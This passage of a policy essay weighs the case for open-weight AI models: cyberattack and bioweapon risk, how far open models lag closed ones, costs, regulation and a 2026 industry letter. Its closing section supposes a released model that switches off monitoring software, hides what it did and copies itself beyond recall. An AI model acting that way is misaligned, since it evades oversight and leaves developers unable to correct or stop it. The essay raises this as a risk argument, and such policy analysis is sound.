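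But the program's maintainers have the model too. Say they fix 90% of the flaws:

| Companies that install the fixes promptly | Share of openings closed | Break-ins a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 380 |
| 56% | about 50% | about 1,000 |
| 30% | 27% | 1,460 |

With the same model and attackers, the release prevents 620 break-ins a year at 90% adoption and causes 460 at 30%. If maintainers fix only one flaw in eight, as in Anthropic's count so far, break-ins rise to 1,750 even if every company installs every fix. These invented numbers also favor defenders, because they leave out that a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was and lets them concentrate on companies that have not installed it.

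If maintainers get the model six months before everyone else, many companies can install the fixes before most attackers have it. That is a reason to delay a release, but not to keep the model closed forever, and the delay only helps if somebody pays for the repairs in the meantime.

### Biological weapons

The foundation's answer does not carry over to biology, because defenders can't patch the human body as they patch software. If a model helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, a hospital with the same model would be hardly any safer. Scientists might use the model to design a vaccine faster, but they would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and get it to people, which would take months at best while the disease spread.

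An attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests. It is therefore fair to ask about marginal risk here too, which depends on whether a model supplies a step that the attacker could not manage alone.

Some specialised biological AI tools with high potential for misuse are already public. According to the think tank BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. Small risks add up if defenders of open models dismiss each new release as adding little. General models, which these figures don't cover, may add to the problem, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

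Filtering is more promising for biology than for hacking. A model can hardly become excellent at programming without also getting better at finding flaws in programs, but it can write software, translate contracts and teach school chemistry without knowledge of how to make a virus more contagious. Developers could leave that knowledge out of an open-weight model with little loss to most users, and provide it to vaccine researchers through a closed service.

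## Wider access and the case against restricting open models

Zemlin usually argues against restricting open AI in a sentence or two that combine several reasons. He says that the feared harms are speculation, that companies warn of them to protect their own business, and that restriction would fail anyway. He also says that cheap, widely available AI is good for nearly everyone.

### Speculation and self-interest

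Zemlin complained on Intel's podcast that the warnings about AI were vague, which was a fair complaint in 2023. A regulator can do little with a warning that doesn't specify which model might cause harm, who might be harmed or when.

Warnings about hacking have since become specific. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on security fixes that had been public for a while but had not yet reached Firefox users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from a victim. The hacking danger is therefore no longer a guess about the 2040s, though warnings about engineered epidemics are still less certain.

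A company's warning can be true even if the company stands to profit from it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya examined Anthropic's views on open models. It found the company's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies. Anyone who distrusts Anthropic can look at the British government's tests instead.

Companies' positions have also become harder to predict since 2023. OpenAI and Google sell mostly closed models, yet both signed a letter defending open weights in July 2026. Days later, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), even though this could hold back their own employers.

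### DeepSeek and the claim that restriction fails

Zemlin called restriction "futile at best" in December 2023 and explained why more fully in his two posts about DeepSeek in February 2025. He wrote that DeepSeek had cleverly combined well-known training techniques, rather than making a great discovery, and had published a paper describing the process. It had also used its R1 model to write examples of reasoning, fine-tuned smaller Llama and Qwen models on them, and released the resulting models. Zemlin thought this technique, called distillation, would make any AI advance very hard to keep "locked in a bottle".

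He gave other examples of fast copying. Five more open versions of OpenAI's research tool had appeared besides Hugging Face's. Stanford researchers had taught an open model to reason with 1,000 examples and 26 minutes of training, for $30.

All this is good evidence that techniques spread quickly, but weaker evidence that powerful models do, because the cheap copies all relied on expensive models that someone else had already trained. Zemlin acknowledged that the Stanford team's base model had cost far more than $30.

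His comparison of open technology to rain has the same weakness. Nobody decides that it will rain, but a company has to buy or rent a huge number of chips to train a leading model and then choose to publish the weights. Governments can influence both decisions. Zemlin also wrote that artificially halting scientific development "has never worked in any long-run term". The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, yet only nine countries have them, largely because the materials are hard to make and governments watch them closely.

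Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to control chips for a similar reason. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, he argued that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that large-scale distillation lets Chinese companies get within a few months of the leaders. He and Zemlin agree that distillation spreads abilities fast. But distillation requires a steady supply of answers from the stronger model, which a closed developer can try to cut off. Once a company publishes the weights, copying the model costs almost nothing, and the comparison with uranium is no longer useful.

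### How far open models lag behind

In 2025, Zemlin said open models lagged closed ones by 24 hours. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the lag at 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, the model that prompted Zemlin's posts. Raschka, an AI researcher and author, counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the open model's score and the release of the open model's weights.

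Epoch AI instead takes the best open model available on each day and finds the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This method favors open models, because one that is probably slightly worse can count as having caught up. When Epoch required a higher score outright, its estimate of the average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
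|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, at release | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release in November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, at release in December 2026 | 175 days |

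The lag of three to six months in Zemlin's May 2026 slides is therefore about right for general ability. His phrase "measured in weeks", on the same slide, would fit only an exceptional release such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. No better open model had followed even that one by 3 December, and so it was then 93 days behind.

The slide also describes the gap as shrinking from years in 2022 to a year in 2024 and weeks in 2026. Data from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives some support for the early part of this account. On its four benchmarks, open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. But Raschka puts that model only 71 days behind the best closed models, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. The later part of the account is doubtful. The average lag in Epoch's data rose slightly in 2026, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis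 of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, a few weeks before Zemlin was writing.

The true gap may be larger than most of these figures. In the same analysis, open models were eight to ten months behind on benchmarks with private questions, compared with four to six months on public ones. Epoch suspects that developers of open models tune them harder for the public tests. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, and these comparisons leave out models that outsiders cannot test.

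### What a few months' delay is worth

Suppose a new closed model reveals that a hospital group's software has many security flaws, and the group needs nine months to replace it. If an equally capable open-weight model comes out after four months, attackers can use it against the hospitals for five months. If a rule delays the open model by another six months, the hospitals finish with a month to spare. The rule protects them from everyone who needed that model to attack them, though Zemlin could call it futile because the model still comes out.

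Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI makes a similar point in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, saying that a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. A delay would mostly hold back attackers with less skill and money, who far outnumber hostile governments. It would do less against those governments, which may be able to build or steal what they need.

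How much a delay helps also depends on what defenders do with it. Between April and early November 2026, Anthropic learned of patches for about 90 a month of the flaws it had reported. At that rate, four more months would add patches for about 360 flaws, while more than 4,000 are still waiting. Paying more people to write patches might achieve more than a longer delay. For biology, a few months would hardly matter, because Amodei expects defence against an engineered virus to take years even if things go well. A restriction there would have to last much longer to be worth having.

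Zemlin's futility argument is strongest when a country restricts only its own developers. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was Chinese, and Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, about three months behind it. If the US government had blocked Ergo's release, attackers would have lost very little, since they could already download the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not help much either because, as Amodei points out, the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

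That leaves measures that affect what Chinese companies can build or choose to release, such as export controls on chips and Amodei's proposal for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models. Amodei says the tests would have to include China, and he thinks Beijing might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest. If it refuses, Zemlin is largely right to oppose restricting releases in the West, though he would still have no argument against using the present lag to prepare.

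### The benefits of wider access

The economic case for open models is much easier to accept. A company can run a small model on its own machines for routine work and pay for a leading closed model only when it needs one. Several firms can offer the same open model, so they have to compete on price. Even customers who never use an open model may benefit, because closed developers have to keep their prices down.

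Zemlin's 2026 slides say that open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones and perform about 90% as well. These figures match those in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, a study by Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle, the Linux Foundation's chief economist. The $24.8 billion figure also comes from this study. Nagle and Yue compared benchmark scores with prices and usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many competing models. Closed models handled about 80% of the usage. The researchers looked for customers who paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on the benchmarks, calculated what they would save by switching, and scaled the result up to the whole market.

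The estimate measures savings for customers, so much of Zemlin's "unrealized enterprise value" is not new wealth but money that customers would keep instead of paying to closed developers. The estimate also treats a benchmark score as a good measure of what a customer wants, though a bank might reasonably pay extra for reliability, technical support or a supplier it can hold legally liable. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they can switch models easily, so extrapolating from them to every business requires a large assumption.

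The discount varies a lot too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model at 60% of the closed leader's price in September, well above a sixth. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost about 2% as much as a comparable Claude model, and attackers get the same discount.

Even with free weights, users need chips to run a model, and the largest open models need hardware that few small firms own. In February 2025 Zemlin called the division between "GPU richies and GPU poors" a "moot point", but the next year his foundation signed a letter asking policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, which suggests that the division remained. Smaller models do help. Epoch found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

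Zemlin's supporters can cite a better example of the risk of depending on closed services than any he has given. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A business that had built its products on those models had to find a substitute or do without for nearly three weeks. Nobody could have switched off an open-weight model running on the business's own machines.

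That is a good reason for a customer to keep an open model ready, at least as a backup. But officials who believed a model was dangerous would see the withdrawal as proof that closed models can be controlled. They could not have recalled weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. Customers can be safe from such an order only if the government has lost the power to give it, even when the order is wise.

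### Laws and inquiries

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study open weights and make recommendations. Zemlin made his "futile" remark while the study was under way. In July 2024 the NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being, because it had too little evidence of added risk. It wanted the government to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew, which makes sense only if restriction can work. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

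The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some of its documentation requirements if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

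That threshold is outdated because training has become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained its open-weight Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, a little over half the limit. OpenAI used perhaps eleven times as many for GPT-5, which scored only slightly higher on Epoch's index. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as risky, but only if it knows about the model.

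California's SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Defenders of open models feared developers would become liable for what strangers did with modified copies, and legislators narrowed the bill in response. The final shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Kimi K2.5 suggests he had a point, although that point supports testing what models can do rather than leaving them alone.

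### The July 2026 letter and the House report

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, and officials in Washington began to talk about cracking down on Chinese AI, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026). A week later, on 24 July, the Linux Foundation and 24 other organisations published an open letter defending open weights.

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the first version of the letter, argues that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. The foundation repeated the letter's security argument in its own post three days later. The letter asks policymakers to fund computing power, shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". It also defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for narrow legal remedies for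 its unlawful uses.

The letter's title fits awkwardly with Zemlin's earlier views. In February 2025 he complained that people talked too much about America versus China, and predicted that open source would be good for both countries. Seventeen months later his foundation signed the letter, which is about American leadership.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face were among the first signatories. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy, lists roughly 270 names, including Amazon. Anthropic was the only frontier AI lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

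On 27 July, Amodei agreed with much of the letter and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which he called a public good when they have no dangerous capabilities. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more. The letter is more cautious than he suggests, since it says openness "may be" among the most important paths to safety. Still, it asks governments to act as though that were settled, while Amodei wants each powerful model, open or closed, tested before release.

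The Linux Foundation could accept some of this. It told policymakers in July that the important distinction was between "transparent and secure" and "opaque and unexamined" systems, and a compulsory test is one way to examine a model. But Amodei's proposal has little purpose if a developer can still release an open-weight model that fails the test, and the foundation has not said whether it would accept a government order to withhold such a model.

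Mozilla, which signed the letter, wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". But on 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models in their place.

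The chairs have therefore accepted much of Zemlin's case for access while rejecting his view that the real struggle is between open and closed. He said people who called DeepSeek a "trojan horse" were uninformed. But a buyer who cannot rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting a model's weights has a reason to care who trained it. That applies to American models too, though an American buyer may find it easier to hold an American developer to account.

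### Loss of control

Besides misuse by people with bad intentions, some researchers worry about a model that pursues goals its developer never intended and resists correction. Suppose a company releases such a model's weights after it has behaved well in every test. Three months later, users who let it work alone for days at a time discover that it switches off monitoring software and hides what it has done. The company could shut down a closed model that afternoon, unless the model had already copied itself elsewhere, but once the weights are public, the company can only publish a warning and hope that thousands of users delete their copies.

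Amodei lists "serious alignment problems", meaning goals or behaviour that developers did not intend, among his reasons for testing models before release. Zemlin has said almost nothing about this danger. One of his 2026 slides reads "Forget the AGI debate", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at nearly everything. He adds on the slide that AI is transformative whether or not AGI ever arrives, and gives examples of companies that already use it. He was telling his audience to use AI, and did not address the worry about controlling it.

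The July letter from other advocates of open weights answers that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that many independent researchers are more likely to find a fault and develop a safeguard. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that keeping weights private does not guarantee control either. AISI is worried about open weights but says some of its own safety research depends on them.

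But finding a fault in a model does not make it possible to recall the copies already released. A wider variety of models, which the letter also calls for, would keep one fault from affecting everyone at once. It would not help much against a model that can spread by itself, because one such model is enough to cause harm, and every additional release adds another chance of releasing one.

For now, open models' limited ability to work unsupervised makes this less likely, but that ability is growing quickly. Mozilla estimates that open models can complete tasks of a given length, measured by how long a person would need, about 4.4 months after closed ones can. It also estimates that the length open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, which would make it about eight times as long within a year.
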